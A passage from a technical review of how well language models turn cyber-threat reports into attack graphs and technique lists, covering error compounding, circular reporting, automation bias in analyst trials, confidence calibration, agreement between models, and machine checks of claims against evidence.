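About one in 20 identifiers didn't exist in the version of ATT&CK that the researchers used. The prompt required valid identifiers but didn't list them, so this rate gives some idea of how often a model produces invalid ones when it isn't given a list.

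A simulation can work and still be a poor copy of the attack. In the Korean tests, about a quarter of the techniques in the playbooks weren't in the reports, and the playbooks left out nearly half of the techniques that were. Most steps still ran, and all 11 attacks reached their final goal. For one report, on a campaign that exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, every identifier was valid and 92% of the steps ran, but only 54% of the playbook's techniques appeared in the report.

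A step can run without being faithful to the report for several reasons. The rewriting stage changes commands until they work in the test network, regardless of what the original attacker did. The prompt also told the model that when a real command was impossible, it should write a stand-in, such as a command that only prints text, so a step could succeed without attacking anything. *AutoSUT* (2026) shows that several different victim networks can fit the same behaviour in public ATT&CK data, so success in one test network doesn't show how the attack worked in the victim's network.

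The technique-matching scores also have weaknesses. Choi and colleagues found that the model sometimes combined two techniques in one step, for example by creating and starting a Windows service with a single command. The scoring credited only one of the two, which lowers recall. One of the AURORA reports listed only five technique identifiers, so the answer key may have missed techniques described in the report's text. Still, precision was lower on the AURORA reports, so results from well-organised reports may not apply to ordinary ones.

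A team whose defences stop the simulated attack may believe they would also stop the reported one, even though it hasn't tested the techniques that the playbook left out. Choi and colleagues turned off security software such as Windows Defender, so their results don't show which steps a defended network would have detected.

### The cost of a false claim and the cost of an omission

Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed preferred language models to raise false alarms rather than miss attacks. An analyst can review and discard a false alarm, but a missed attack may do far more harm.

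A simple calculation shows when this reasoning holds. Let p be the probability that a step happened, F the cost of acting on it if it didn't, and M the cost of ignoring it if it did. Acting is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M).

If ignoring a real step would do four times as much harm as acting on a false one, the threshold for acting is a 20% chance that the step is real. A step with a 30% chance would then justify a quick search of the logs. If the proposed action is to shut down an important server, the harm from acting on a false step (F) may be as large as the harm from ignoring a real one (M), which raises the threshold to 50%. The same step can therefore justify the search but not the shutdown, so the people deciding need to know that it is a conjecture.

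The preference for false alarms over omissions suits alerts better than attack graphs. Little depends on a false alert once an analyst closes it, but a false step in a graph can stay there and shape later decisions. It can also lead analysts to miss something, as happened with the silent detection rule and the unexamined source of the password.

### How errors accumulate along a chain

Some decisions depend on a whole attack path. If the report supports each link in the path with probability p, and errors are independent, the probability that it supports all n links is pⁿ.

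In the last section, 34 of Claude Opus 4.8's 48 links and 38 of GPT-5.5's 67 links were correct. Those links joined software to techniques and file hashes, not one attack step to another, so they serve only as an illustration here:

| Links in the chain | p = 34/48 (71%) | p = 38/67 (57%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 57% |
| 3 | 36% | 18% |
| 5 | 18% | 6% |
| 10 | 3% | 0.3% |

For a five-link chain to have a 90% chance of full support, p would have to be about 98%.

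The errors are probably not independent, though, because one mistake can affect several links. In the fictional graph, the unsupported claim of password theft produces both bad links, and in the Sodinokibi example one shared computer name joined separate attacks. Reports also differ in clarity, so a model is likely to make few errors on some and many on others.

Suppose half of all reports are clear, with 95% of links supported, and half are vague, with about 47% supported. The average is still 71%. But the chance that a five-link chain has full support is 77% for a clear report and 2% for a vague one, which gives an average of 40%, more than twice the 18% in the table. In general, if q is the share of supported links for a given report, and errors are independent within each report, then

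average of qⁿ ≥ (average of q)ⁿ.

When errors cluster like this, more chains have no errors, but the faulty chains contain more of them. The average stays at about 1.5 unsupported links per five-link chain.

Dependence can also make the result worse. If a system always joins the separate parts of a report into one path, and adds exactly one unsupported link to every five-link chain, each link has an 80% chance of support. If the links were independent, 33% of chains would be intact, but here none are. If a team knows only that p is 71%, the chance that a five-link chain has full support could be anywhere from 0% to 71%. To find out, the team would have to check whole chains, not just a sample of separate links.

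### Circular reporting

An unsupported claim can also spread beyond the team that drafted it. Circular reporting occurs when several sources repeat one claim and readers mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. Suppose a company publishes the fictional graph, including the unsupported claim of password theft. A second company summarises the graph without saying where the technique came from. A third adds the technique to its profile of the group and cites both. Anyone who looks up the group now finds three sources for the technique, all based on the same unsupported model output.

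Counting copied reports as independent can make an analyst too confident that an attacker used a technique. Suppose the analyst starts at odds of 1 to 1, and an independent report of the technique is three times as likely to appear if the attacker used it as if they didn't. Three independent reports would raise the odds to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. If the second and third reports copied the first, the odds should be only 3 to 1, or 75%. If the first was also a guess with no evidence behind it, the probability should stay at 50%.

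Chen and colleagues describe analysts drafting new reports partly from published ones, but it is hard to tell how often vendors copy one another's claims. Suarez-Roman and colleagues extracted data from 12,723 reports covering two decades. Using 9,359 of them, they compared the details different vendors had published about the same groups, namely their techniques, their motives, and their victims' countries and industries. They then divided the number of details both vendors had reported by the number either had reported.

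The study found that overlap between vendors was usually low, averaging 23.4% among the 30 vendors with the most reports and 1.3% among all vendors, although a few pairs exceeded 75%. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites an earlier study by Bouwman and colleagues that found an overlap of 2.5% to 4.0% between vendors.

These figures measure overlap, not copying. Suarez-Roman and colleagues suggest that the most similar pairs of vendors can probably see the same threats, but copying could produce the same pattern. Two vendors with little overall overlap may still share one copied error.

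Low overlap also means analysts often can't find independent confirmation. Only 15.9% of the reports listed any techniques. Even for the 100 groups that appeared most often, the vendor with the most information typically supplied less than 30% of the published details. An analyst who finds a second source for a technique should therefore check whether it drew on the first.

Language models can create false confirmation without anyone copying a report. In one example from Suarez-Roman and colleagues, a report described a Zeus malware attack without naming the victim, and o3 correctly added that it was the US Department of Transportation. Other reports listed no techniques, and the researchers concluded that o3 had looked up the malware on VirusTotal, a public malware database, and added techniques from there. They counted these additions as errors, even when the facts were right, because they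 wanted a record of what each report contained. In a database without that rule, a fact from one source could appear under two reports and seem to have two independent sources.

Corrections may not reach the copies either. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026), a study of shared YARA rules (patterns for recognising malware files), reports that when someone updates a rule in its original collection, copies elsewhere stay unchanged. One collection of more than 2.4 million rules had added them an average of 3,021 days (about eight years) after their creation. Copied techniques and causal links could also stay uncorrected, especially if the copy doesn't identify its source.

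### Automation bias and anchoring

A reviewer could catch many of these errors before publication, but the draft can influence the reviewer too. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence or one's own checks, can lead a reviewer to accept a false claim or to overlook something because the machine didn't mention it. Anchoring is the tendency for a first answer, from a machine or a person, to pull later judgements towards it. A reviewer who starts with a finished graph might correct a few labels but never consider a different sequence of events.

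Practitioners take this problem seriously. In almost all of Thurner and colleagues' interviews, over-reliance received the highest rating of the five risks that the researchers presented, which also included hallucinations and data leakage. Participants gave seven reasons for it:

- Analysts with less expertise trust suggestions more readily.
- Regular use weakens their ability to check independently.
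- Growing trust gradually turns into uncritical acceptance.
- Time pressure makes the model's answer a tempting shortcut.
- Tired analysts have less energy for critical thought.
- A wrong explanation can still be coherent and convincing.
- People feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine.

One manager described how over-reliance on a model might develop. People find that the model works well, skip a review because it is easier, and then skip more, until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing. A few participants admitted they didn't always check a model's output. The manager's view and these admissions don't show how often over-reliance causes mistakes.

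The risk remains even when a person makes the final decision. Singh and colleagues studied 3,090 queries that 45 SOC analysts sent to language models over 10 months. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) summarises their findings: the analysts mainly wanted help with understanding technical data and with writing, and made the decisions themselves. An attack graph is also an aid to understanding, so an analyst who misunderstands the attack because of a faulty graph may make a bad decision even if the model never recommends one.

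### Experiments with security analysts

The best test of automation bias in security work comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which tested a Microsoft product that judges whether emails reported by employees are malicious. Bono works for Microsoft, but the 167 security analysts in the trial came from outside the company.

Each analyst classified 25 real emails. A control group of 52 worked without the AI agent. Another group of 56 saw its verdicts and short explanations, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. The remaining 59 had the same order but didn't know that an AI had set it. Bono paid analysts more for working quickly and accurately, and gave four points for recognising a malicious email and one for a harmless one.

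The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono created some. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email with a false "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict, each with a plausible explanation. The table compares how often analysts with and without the agent gave the wrong answer:

| Agent's verdict | Wrong answers with the agent | Wrong answers without it |
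|---|---|---|
| "Not malicious", wrongly | 46% | 17% |
| "Malicious", wrongly | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correctly | 14% | 35% |
| "Malicious", correctly | 12% | 18% |

A false "not malicious" verdict made analysts 29 percentage points more likely to miss an attack, while a false "malicious" verdict had no statistically significant effect. Bono concludes that analysts didn't simply approve the agent's "malicious" verdicts, and notes that they spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did.

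That conclusion is less certain than the finding about missed attacks. Each analyst saw only one false "malicious" verdict, so the comparison uses only about 50 decisions per group. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 6-point difference runs from −13 to +25 points, so the effect could still be substantial.

*From Text to Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the share of an AI's wrong answers that people agree with. It was 54% for false "malicious" verdicts and 46% for false "not malicious" ones. But nearly half of the control group also thought the harmless emails were malicious, so most of the analysts who agreed with the false "malicious" verdicts would probably have made the same mistake without the AI.

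Trusting the agent was also reasonable in many cases. Bono had accurately told the analysts that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were 95% correct. Each queue had 20 emails with that verdict, and analysts with the agent classified about 16.9 of them correctly, compared with 13.2 in the control group. They still score higher if catching an attack counts four times as much as clearing a harmless email, as in Bono's scoring. On these figures, the control group would score higher only if catching an attack counted about 14 times as much.

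Bono estimated from the trial's data that the agent would help most when analysts reviewed only the emails it classified as malicious, which is how the product normally works. If the agent made no mistakes, as on the original emails, analysts would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and their average F1 would rise from 0.53 to 0.93. If the agent had 80% precision and recall, and 20% of all emails were malicious, analysts would still find 3.1 times as many per minute. Most of the speed gain would come from not checking the other emails.

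A wrong "not malicious" verdict resembles an omission from an attack graph, while wrongly calling an email malicious is like making a false claim. The trial therefore gives some reason to worry that reviewers will overlook what a draft leaves out. But judging one email is much simpler than checking a graph with dozens of connected claims, so the effect may differ in size for graphs.

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied 48 reverse engineers, people who work out what a program does without its original source code. Half were novices and half were experts. Each analysed two programs, with a language model's help on one chosen at random. The model raised the novices' rate of comprehension by about 98%, to the level of the experts, who gained little.

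The model also sped up work on functions that used well-known algorithms by up to 2.4 times. But its invented findings sometimes hindered experts, especially when they were looking for vulnerabilities. Participants recovered at least 66% more names, comments and other details with the model, but most of the details it supplied were unhelpful. The researchers recruited participants in 2024 and 2025, so newer models might do better.

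Some practitioners in Thurner and colleagues' study argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, even though many consider models most useful to junior staff. The reverse-engineering results suggest that even expertise doesn't give full protection.

Explanations may not solve the problem. *From Text to Trust* tested language-model analyses outside security, with people predicting others' incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. Participants already had a recommendation from an AI model, and adding the written analysis didn't significantly change their accuracy or their over-reliance. Many of Thurner and colleagues' participants wanted reasoning and sources so that they could check an answer, but one warned that models can give sound reasoning for a wrong answer, and another that models' citations aren't always reliable.

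Bono's trial can't separate automation bias from anchoring, because the analysts with the agent saw its verdict before they decided. In a trial with attack graphs, researchers could give every reviewer the same flawed draft but tell half of them that a colleague had drawn it. If automation bias were responsible, the reviewers told this should find more of the errors. Another group could sketch the attack from the report before seeing the draft, which would show how much the draft had anchored everyone else.

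## Whether confidence scores and agreement between models show which claims are right

An AI-drafted attack graph may contain dozens of claims, and few reviewers have time to check them all with equal care. A score showing how far to trust each claim would help. A program can produce one by prompting the model to rate its confidence, by running the model several times and counting how often the claim recurs, or by counting how many different models produce the claim. But a score of 90 on the OS Credential Dumping box in the fictional graph means little until someone has tested how often claims with that score are right.

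### Consistency, ranking and calibration

A score can be useful in one way and useless in another, so it helps to keep three properties apart.

**Consistency** means the same input gives the same result each time. Mezzi and colleagues ran their models ten times on the same reports. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's precision for attack vectors stayed at 0.42 to 0.43, so its results were consistent even though more than half of the attack vectors it named were wrong.

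**Ranking** means that right claims tend to score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right claim scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and a value of 1 means every right claim scores higher than every wrong one.

**Calibration** means that the score matches how often claims are right. Of all the claims with a score of 80%, 80% should be right. Researchers often measure it with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the claims into groups with similar scores, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

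ECE = Σ (claims in group / all claims) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose a model lists ten techniques and gives each one a confidence of either 90% or 60%:

| Confidence | Claims | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 3 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 60% | 4 | 1 | 25% | 0.35 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.38, which is poor. The AUROC is 0.625, so the scores rank the claims slightly better than chance. Replacing every 90% with 50% and every 60% with 25% would reduce the ECE to zero, but the AUROC would stay the same because the order of the claims wouldn't change. A program that gave all ten claims a score of 40% would also have an ECE of zero, because four of the ten are right, but its scores wouldn't help a reviewer decide which claims to check first.

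In *When to Trust the Map* (2026), Heo, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.2 match descriptions of vehicle vulnerabilities to techniques in an automotive counterpart of ATT&CK. A confidence score based only on how often each match recurred had an ECE of 0.059 and an AUROC of 0.705. Adding a check against the text of the description barely changed the ECE, to 0.057, but raised the AUROC to 0.868. Comparing only the ECEs would have missed this improvement in separating correct matches from incorrect ones.

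### Stated confidence

Stated confidence is the number from 0 to 100 a model gives when asked how sure it is. In Qian's tests on threat reports, average stated confidence ranged from 80 to more than 90, but only 5% to 32% of the outputs were right. The expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, ranged from 0.53 to 0.94 for the two inexpensive models and from 0.63 to 0.94 for the stronger GPT-6.1-Sol.

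Part of this gap comes from Qian's answer key, which lists only the main entities in each campaign. But the overconfidence remained when Qian rescored a sample with more detailed labels. The scores were also of little use for ranking, because more than 97% of them were between 80 and 100.

Models can understate their confidence as well as overstate it. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Claude Opus 4.6 was right more often than its stated confidence implied. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was so overconfident that it did worse on their measure than someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence.

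The same confidence score can also correspond to different accuracy in different models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a chart-reading test in which GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an average stated confidence of about 98, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%.

A model's stated confidence can still rank its answers when the scores vary more widely. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of settling open problems in geometry before it tried them. The estimates had an AUROC of 0.714. A security team would have to test its own model on the kind of report it produces to know whether the model's confidence ranks answers as well.

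Some models also output a probability for each piece of text they generate. Mezzi and colleagues multiplied these probabilities to get a confidence for each extracted item, which they could do only for GPT-4o. Without worked examples, the expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.13 and 0.28. Further training on labelled reports increased the error for three of the four types of information, including from 0.25 to 0.48 for campaigns.

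Attack Flow's confidence field uses the same range, so if a program copies a model's stated confidence of 90 into it, readers will read it as an analyst's judgment of "very probable".

### Self-consistency

Self-consistency is the share of repeated runs in which a claim appears. Qian ran each model five times on every section of a report, with some randomness in the output, so a technique that appeared in four of the five runs scored 0.8. For vulnerabilities, this score had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16 to 0.21, compared with 0.84 to 0.94 for the models' stated confidence.

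To test ranking, Qian sorted the outputs by each score and asked how much more precise the top 30% were than the whole list. A simpler score, the number of times the name appears in the report, served as a comparison. The table gives the gain in percentage points on the 93 test reports:

| Model and type of output | Self-consistency | Stated confidence | Mentions in report |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, attacker names | +17.9 | +4.2 | +36.7 |
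| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, vulnerabilities | +11.8 | +6.3 | +8.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, techniques | +15.3 | +6.6 | −3.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, attacker names | +22.5 | +31.9 | +34.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, vulnerabilities | +13.1 | +10.9 | +8.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, techniques | +15.7 | +7.6 | −6.3 |

Qian had set a target gain of 10 points in advance. Self-consistency met the target in all six cases, while stated confidence met it in two. On the other 222 reports, self-consistency met it in four of six cases, and its gains for vulnerabilities were only about 6 points.

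Counting mentions works best for attacker names, probably because a report repeats the name of its main subject. For techniques, it does slightly worse than random ordering because reports often describe a technique without naming it.

Qian then simulated an analyst who has time to review only part of the list, starting with the identifiers that had the highest self-consistency. For vulnerabilities, the top 20% contained 96% of the correct identifiers. Most of what the analyst would read is still wrong, because only 5% to 6% of the full list was right. If the top fifth contains 96% of those, roughly one in four of the identifiers in it is right. Qian gives a precision of 0.17 to 0.19 for the top group, which fits the top 30% better than the top 20%.

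Self-consistency worked much less well for attacker names. When the names were ranked by self-consistency, 11 of the first 13 were wrong, and an analyst would have had to review about 30% of the list before doing better than with a random order. This is probably because the model extracts a prominent background mention in every run. Combining self-consistency with the number of mentions worked much better. In the top group, 64% to 73% of names were right, compared with 27% to 32% overall.

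Nobody measured how long a real analyst would take. The simulation treats every item as equal work, although rejecting a stray identifier may take seconds and deciding which group carried out an attack may take an hour. Qian also had to set new cut-off scores for 30 newer reports, although the ranking still helped there.

### What repetition measures

Qian also tested confidence on false text by adding to each of 45 cases one sentence that wrongly linked a vulnerability to the attack. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted the false vulnerability in 95.6% of cases and GLM-5.3-Flash in all of them. The average stated confidence for the false entries was 98.0 for DeepSeek and 85.6 for GLM, about the same as for the real ones. The false entries recurred in 89% of repeated runs.

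In one sense the models worked correctly. If a report plainly says that attackers exploited a vulnerability, a program that extracts what the report says should include that claim. But the scores stayed high even though the claim was false, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a claim is true.

In another version of the test, the models did misread the text. The added sentence mentioned a vulnerability and said explicitly that it was unrelated to the case, but DeepSeek still attached it to the attack in 26.7% of cases and GLM in 4.5%. Stated confidence was also high for these errors, averaging 98.1. In a third version, a sentence retracting the real vulnerability removed it from 34.1% of DeepSeek's outputs and 76.2% of GLM's. Qian didn't run these tests on GPT-6.1-Sol, and a stronger model might be better at ignoring the vulnerability marked as unrelated.

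Let r be the probability that a particular model extracts a particular claim from a particular text. Five runs give a rough estimate of r, and a hundred give a precise one. But r depends only on the model and the text, so more runs add no evidence about what the attackers did and cannot correct a misreading that the model makes every time. In the fictional report, the sentence about Mimikatz is present in every run, so a model that mistakes it for part of the attack may do so in all five.

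A model can give the same answer in most of its runs and still often be wrong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a test of GPT-4.1 on difficult science questions, in which the model was wrong 48% of the time even where more than 80% of its runs agreed. The paper also cites an error detector that measures how much a model's answers vary. Its AUROC was 0.88 for errors that changed between runs, but 0.46, worse than chance, for errors that the model repeated in all fifteen runs.

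### Agreement between different models

Asking different models should help if they make different mistakes. Valletta and colleagues tested this with TRACE-CTI, a system that stores the techniques other programs extract and records the support for each. They ran six setups on 65 threat reports with human labels. Each setup paired one of two retrievers, which pick out possibly relevant ATT&CK entries, with one of three small models from 2023 or 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5-mini).

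Accepting a technique that any of the six setups had proposed gave a precision of 25.3% and a recall of 88.2%. Requiring all six to agree on the technique for the same sentence raised precision to 90.6% but reduced recall to 16.3%. A team that used the stricter rule would have few wrong techniques to remove but would miss about five out of every six that the human annotators had found.

The starting figure of 25.3% makes the improvement look larger than most teams would see, because it pools the mistakes of all six setups. One setup alone had a precision of 38.0%. The next table shows what happened as the researchers added setups one at a time and always required all of them to agree:

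| Setups that had to agree | Model in the added setup | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Llama 3.1 | 38.0% |
| 2 | Mistral | 65.2% |
| 3 | Mistral, other retriever | 69.6% |
| 4 | Llama 3.1, other retriever | 75.3% |
| 5 | Phi-3.5 | 88.2% |
| 6 | Phi-3.5, other retriever | 90.6% |

The biggest gains came when a model from a new family was added. Setups also disagreed more about which techniques to propose when they used different models, but not when they used different retrievers. This suggests that adding a second model helps more than adding a second version of the first. But the researchers added the models in only one order, and Phi-3.5 proposed the narrowest range of techniques of the three, so requiring its agreement would remove many claims whatever its family.

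All these precision and recall figures are upper limits, because Valletta and colleagues counted a technique as right if the annotators had found it anywhere in the same report, even if the setups had attached it to the wrong sentence.

### Correlated errors

Models' errors are correlated, so when one model is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too. They learn from much of the same public text, including the same threat reports and ATT&CK entries, and when they analyze the same report, any misleading sentence in it is in every model's input. As a result, six models can all make the same mistake, which would rarely happen if their errors were independent.

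*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

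Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much independent evidence a group of models provides. They asked models to judge which of two answers was better. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ, the group is worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Their ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21, which gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their correlation was 0.56. Together they were worth only about 1.4 independent judges, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would.

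A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The best model was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 84.3% for a majority vote of all 15. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer in 87% of cases on average.

More independent evidence doesn't always make a majority vote more accurate, though. Hossain and colleagues found that a mix of strong and weak models provided more independent evidence than the three strong models, but its majority vote on the same questions was slightly less accurate, at 91.5% against 93.3%.

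None of these three studies used threat reports, so the size of the effect in threat reports is unknown, though its direction is probably the same. TRACE-CTI's results come from small models that made fairly different errors. Today's best models would probably make fewer errors, but an error they all made could be harder to notice.

### Keeping agreement separate from trust

Because agreement can be wrong, TRACE-CTI doesn't treat it as a fact. It keeps four kinds of record:

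- A prediction is what one run of one model produced, stored with the sentence, the model, the prompt and the ATT&CK entries that the model received.
- An assertion combines repeated predictions from the same setup and prompt.
- A consensus record notes that at least two setups assigned the same technique to the same sentence.
- The trusted view is the set of assertions that other tools and analysts may use.

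Running a setup again, or with another prompt, doesn't count as an additional vote. Valletta and colleagues ran every combination three times with randomness switched off, and all three runs gave identical results. Counting each run separately would have made one result look like agreement.

An assertion enters the trusted view only with a recorded reason, which can be a human label, an analyst's approval or enough agreement under the team's current policy. In the test, agreement between two setups was enough. The trusted view ended up with 20,209 assertions, and 7,211 stayed outside it.

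The word "trusted" may overstate the reliability of these 20,209 assertions. Of these, 15,561 matched labels that human annotators had already made, which a team reading a new report wouldn't have. The other 4,648 were included only because the models agreed, and the annotators had not found their techniques in those reports. The study's own measure of precision would count these assertions as errors, although the annotators may have missed some techniques, and two of the reports had no labels at all.

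The system also lets a team withdraw a claim. If a security company retracts a report, or the team discovers that one of its models handles a technique badly, the team marks that source or setup as inactive, and the system recalculates the support for everything that depended on it. An assertion that loses its last valid support leaves the trusted view, but the old record still shows what had supported it. This could prevent some of the stale copies that spread between threat databases, at least within one organisation. Valletta and colleagues designed this process but didn't test withdrawal or analyst review.

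### Setting the order of review

Scores are most useful for dividing up work. Heo and colleagues sorted GPT-5.2's 185 proposed matches into three groups by combined score. At the strictest setting, the system accepted 49 automatically, and 43 of those were right. It sent 129 to an analyst, of which 30 were right, and put 7 on hold, all wrong. An analyst would have had about 30% fewer matches to check immediately, but six wrong matches would have been accepted without review.

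Such a system can only sort the matches that the model proposed. The experts identified 98 correct matches, but 25 of them were not among the model's 185 proposals, so no threshold could recover them. Similarly, a step that the model leaves out of an attack graph has no score.

None of these studies scored causal links. Models might well agree on a link because it fits how attacks usually unfold, even if the report doesn't support it. A team could still use agreement to decide which links to check first, but it would have no measured error rate for deciding when to stop.

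In the fictional graph, OS Credential Dumping might appear in every run of every model with a stated confidence of 95. That would be a good reason to look at the claim early, but the reviewer would still have to read the sentence about Mimikatz to find out whether the claim belongs in the graph.

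## Tying each claim to its evidence by machine

Software can compare a claim directly with a report, whereas a confidence score can't show that the report supports the claim. Five checks are possible, and the more directly a check concerns what the attackers did, the harder it is to automate.

### Five checks and the errors they miss

The table gives an error that each check catches and one that it lets through.

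| Check | Error it catches | Error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| The file has a valid format | A missing bracket | T9999, an identifier that doesn't exist |
| The identifier is in the current ATT&CK version | T9999 | Valid Accounts, with an invented quotation as evidence |
| The quoted passage is in the report | The invented quotation | A real sentence about fake network addresses, cited as evidence of a proxy |
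| The passage supports the technique's definition | The sentence cited for the proxy | An arrow from PowerShell to Valid Accounts, when the report supports both steps but not the connection |
| The passage supports the link | That arrow | A mistake by the report's own writer |

Current models rarely fail the format check. In *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026), researchers ran 347 attack tests on Linux and had seven models name the technique from the logs and answer in JSON. Four of the models broke the format at most once. The smallest, Foundation-Sec 8B, broke it 16 times.

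The identifier check needs an up-to-date copy of the catalogue, because a model may have finished training before the latest release. In the same study, the correct labels came from version 19, which MITRE released on 28 April 2026, after the training data of every tested model ended. One version of the prompt included the full list of identifiers with their official names, which should also reduce answers that pair the right name with the wrong number. However, a valid identifier can still refer to a technique that isn't in the report. In Choi and colleagues' simulations, about 95% of the identifiers were valid, but only 74% of the techniques were in the reports.

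A text search can confirm that a quotation appears in the source, but models often quote the wrong part of a document. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) tested this on questions outside security. In one comparison, the model Qwen had an F1 of 49% for citing the right document and 24% for citing the right passage.

Liu and colleagues' system for rebuilding attacks from logs has a similar weakness. It deletes any step that doesn't cite a record the model retrieved, but the cited record may not support the step. On short cases with some irrelevant material, GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 for putting steps in order but only 0.63 for grounding them in evidence.

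A model may also recall an answer from its training and then find a document that agrees with it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls such a citation correct but unfaithful, and notes that nobody can detect this from the model's output alone. An attack graph can still use the citation, because the passage supports the claim however the model found it. The risk is that a model that starts from a recalled answer will cite the closest sentence it finds, even if that sentence doesn't support the claim.

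### How CTI2TTP checks techniques

Comparing a passage with a technique's definition takes judgement, so developers usually give this check to a language model. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CTI2TTP*, describe a system, first named TTPrint, that does this in four stages:

1. A language model lists the attacker's actions as short sentences, keeping details such as tool names, commands and file paths.
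2. An ordinary program finds the evidence span for each action. It scores every run of up to five sentences by the share of the action's words that appear in it, gives common words less weight, and adds credit for matching phrases of two or three words. The highest-scoring run becomes the span.
3. The model reads the action and its span, then proposes five different techniques. It proposes only parent techniques, not sub-techniques.
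4. The model compares each proposal with the span and with MITRE's official description, and scores the support from 0 to 1. The system keeps proposals that score at least 0.7, the lowest score that its instructions define as strong support.

The program copies each span from the report, so it can't be an invented quotation. In a sample of 40 reports with 777 extracted actions, all but one of the spans contained the text supporting the action.

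Having a model propose several techniques for each action helps when a report and ATT&CK use different words. Cheng and colleagues give the example "the malware writes itself to the Run registry key to survive reboots". This describes Boot or Logon Autostart Execution (T1547) but shares almost no words with the technique's name. A model limited to one answer might choose a technique whose name is closer to the report's wording.

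The final stage, verification, removes proposed techniques whose definitions don't match the quoted span. One report mentioned attackers using "spoofed IPs and Mac addresses", and the model proposed Proxy (T1090). The verification stage rejected it because the span didn't describe sending traffic through an intermediary, which the definition requires.

The researchers tested the system on 150 reports published between 2022 and 2025, which together described 125 techniques. Two experts labelled each report separately, and a third settled their disagreements. All the methods in this table used GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

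| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | 69.9% | 50.7% | 58.02% |
| The same, with verification questions | 67.0% | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| CTI2TTP | 82.15% | 95.5% | 87.39% |

These are averages over reports, so the F1 can't be calculated from the other two columns.

For the middle row, the model drafted a list of techniques, wrote questions to test the draft, answered them from the whole report, and revised the list. F1 rose by less than one point, and precision fell slightly. The draft had already missed about half of the techniques, and questions about the listed techniques are a poor way to find the missing ones.

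### Which parts of CTI2TTP matter

Cheng and colleagues also removed one part of the system at a time:

| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 82% | 96% |
| Without extracting actions first | 77% | 76% |
| Without evidence spans | 73% | 77% |
| Without verification | 56% | 79% |

The spans help partly because they restore details that the model's summary omits. In a report on the Horabot malware, the extracted action mentioned only a request to the attacker's server. The original sentence also described the malware then sending stolen email addresses there, which is the evidence for Exfiltration Over C2 Channel (T1041).

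The last row of the table shows lower recall without verification, which is odd because verification can only delete proposals. The system without verification probably still dropped proposals to which the model had assigned low confidence, and some of those were correct. The row therefore compares filtering by the model's initial confidence with filtering by a later check against the span and the definition. The later check did much better on both measures.

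Changing the minimum score lets a team choose between wrong techniques and missed ones:

| Minimum score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.525 or lower | About 63–72% | Above 98% |
| 0.7 | 82% | 96% |
| Above 0.75 | Above 90% | Above 75% |

A team drafting a graph for an analyst to correct might prefer the lowest setting, while a team that sends techniques straight to automatic defences would need the highest.

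The right minimum score depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, CTI2TTP had an F1 of 61.6%, lower than the 68.0% for step-by-step prompting. Gemini accepted 38.5% of the proposals it checked, compared with 25.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Raising the minimum score to 0.85 increased CTI2TTP's F1 with Gemini to 70.9%, but the researchers raised it after seeing the results. A team adopting the method would therefore need some of its own labelled reports to set the score.

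GPT-4o's gain of 29 points was also unusual. The four other models that improved, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v3.2, gained 6 to 13 points. The researchers didn't test any of the strongest models of late 2026, which may need less help or be better verifiers.

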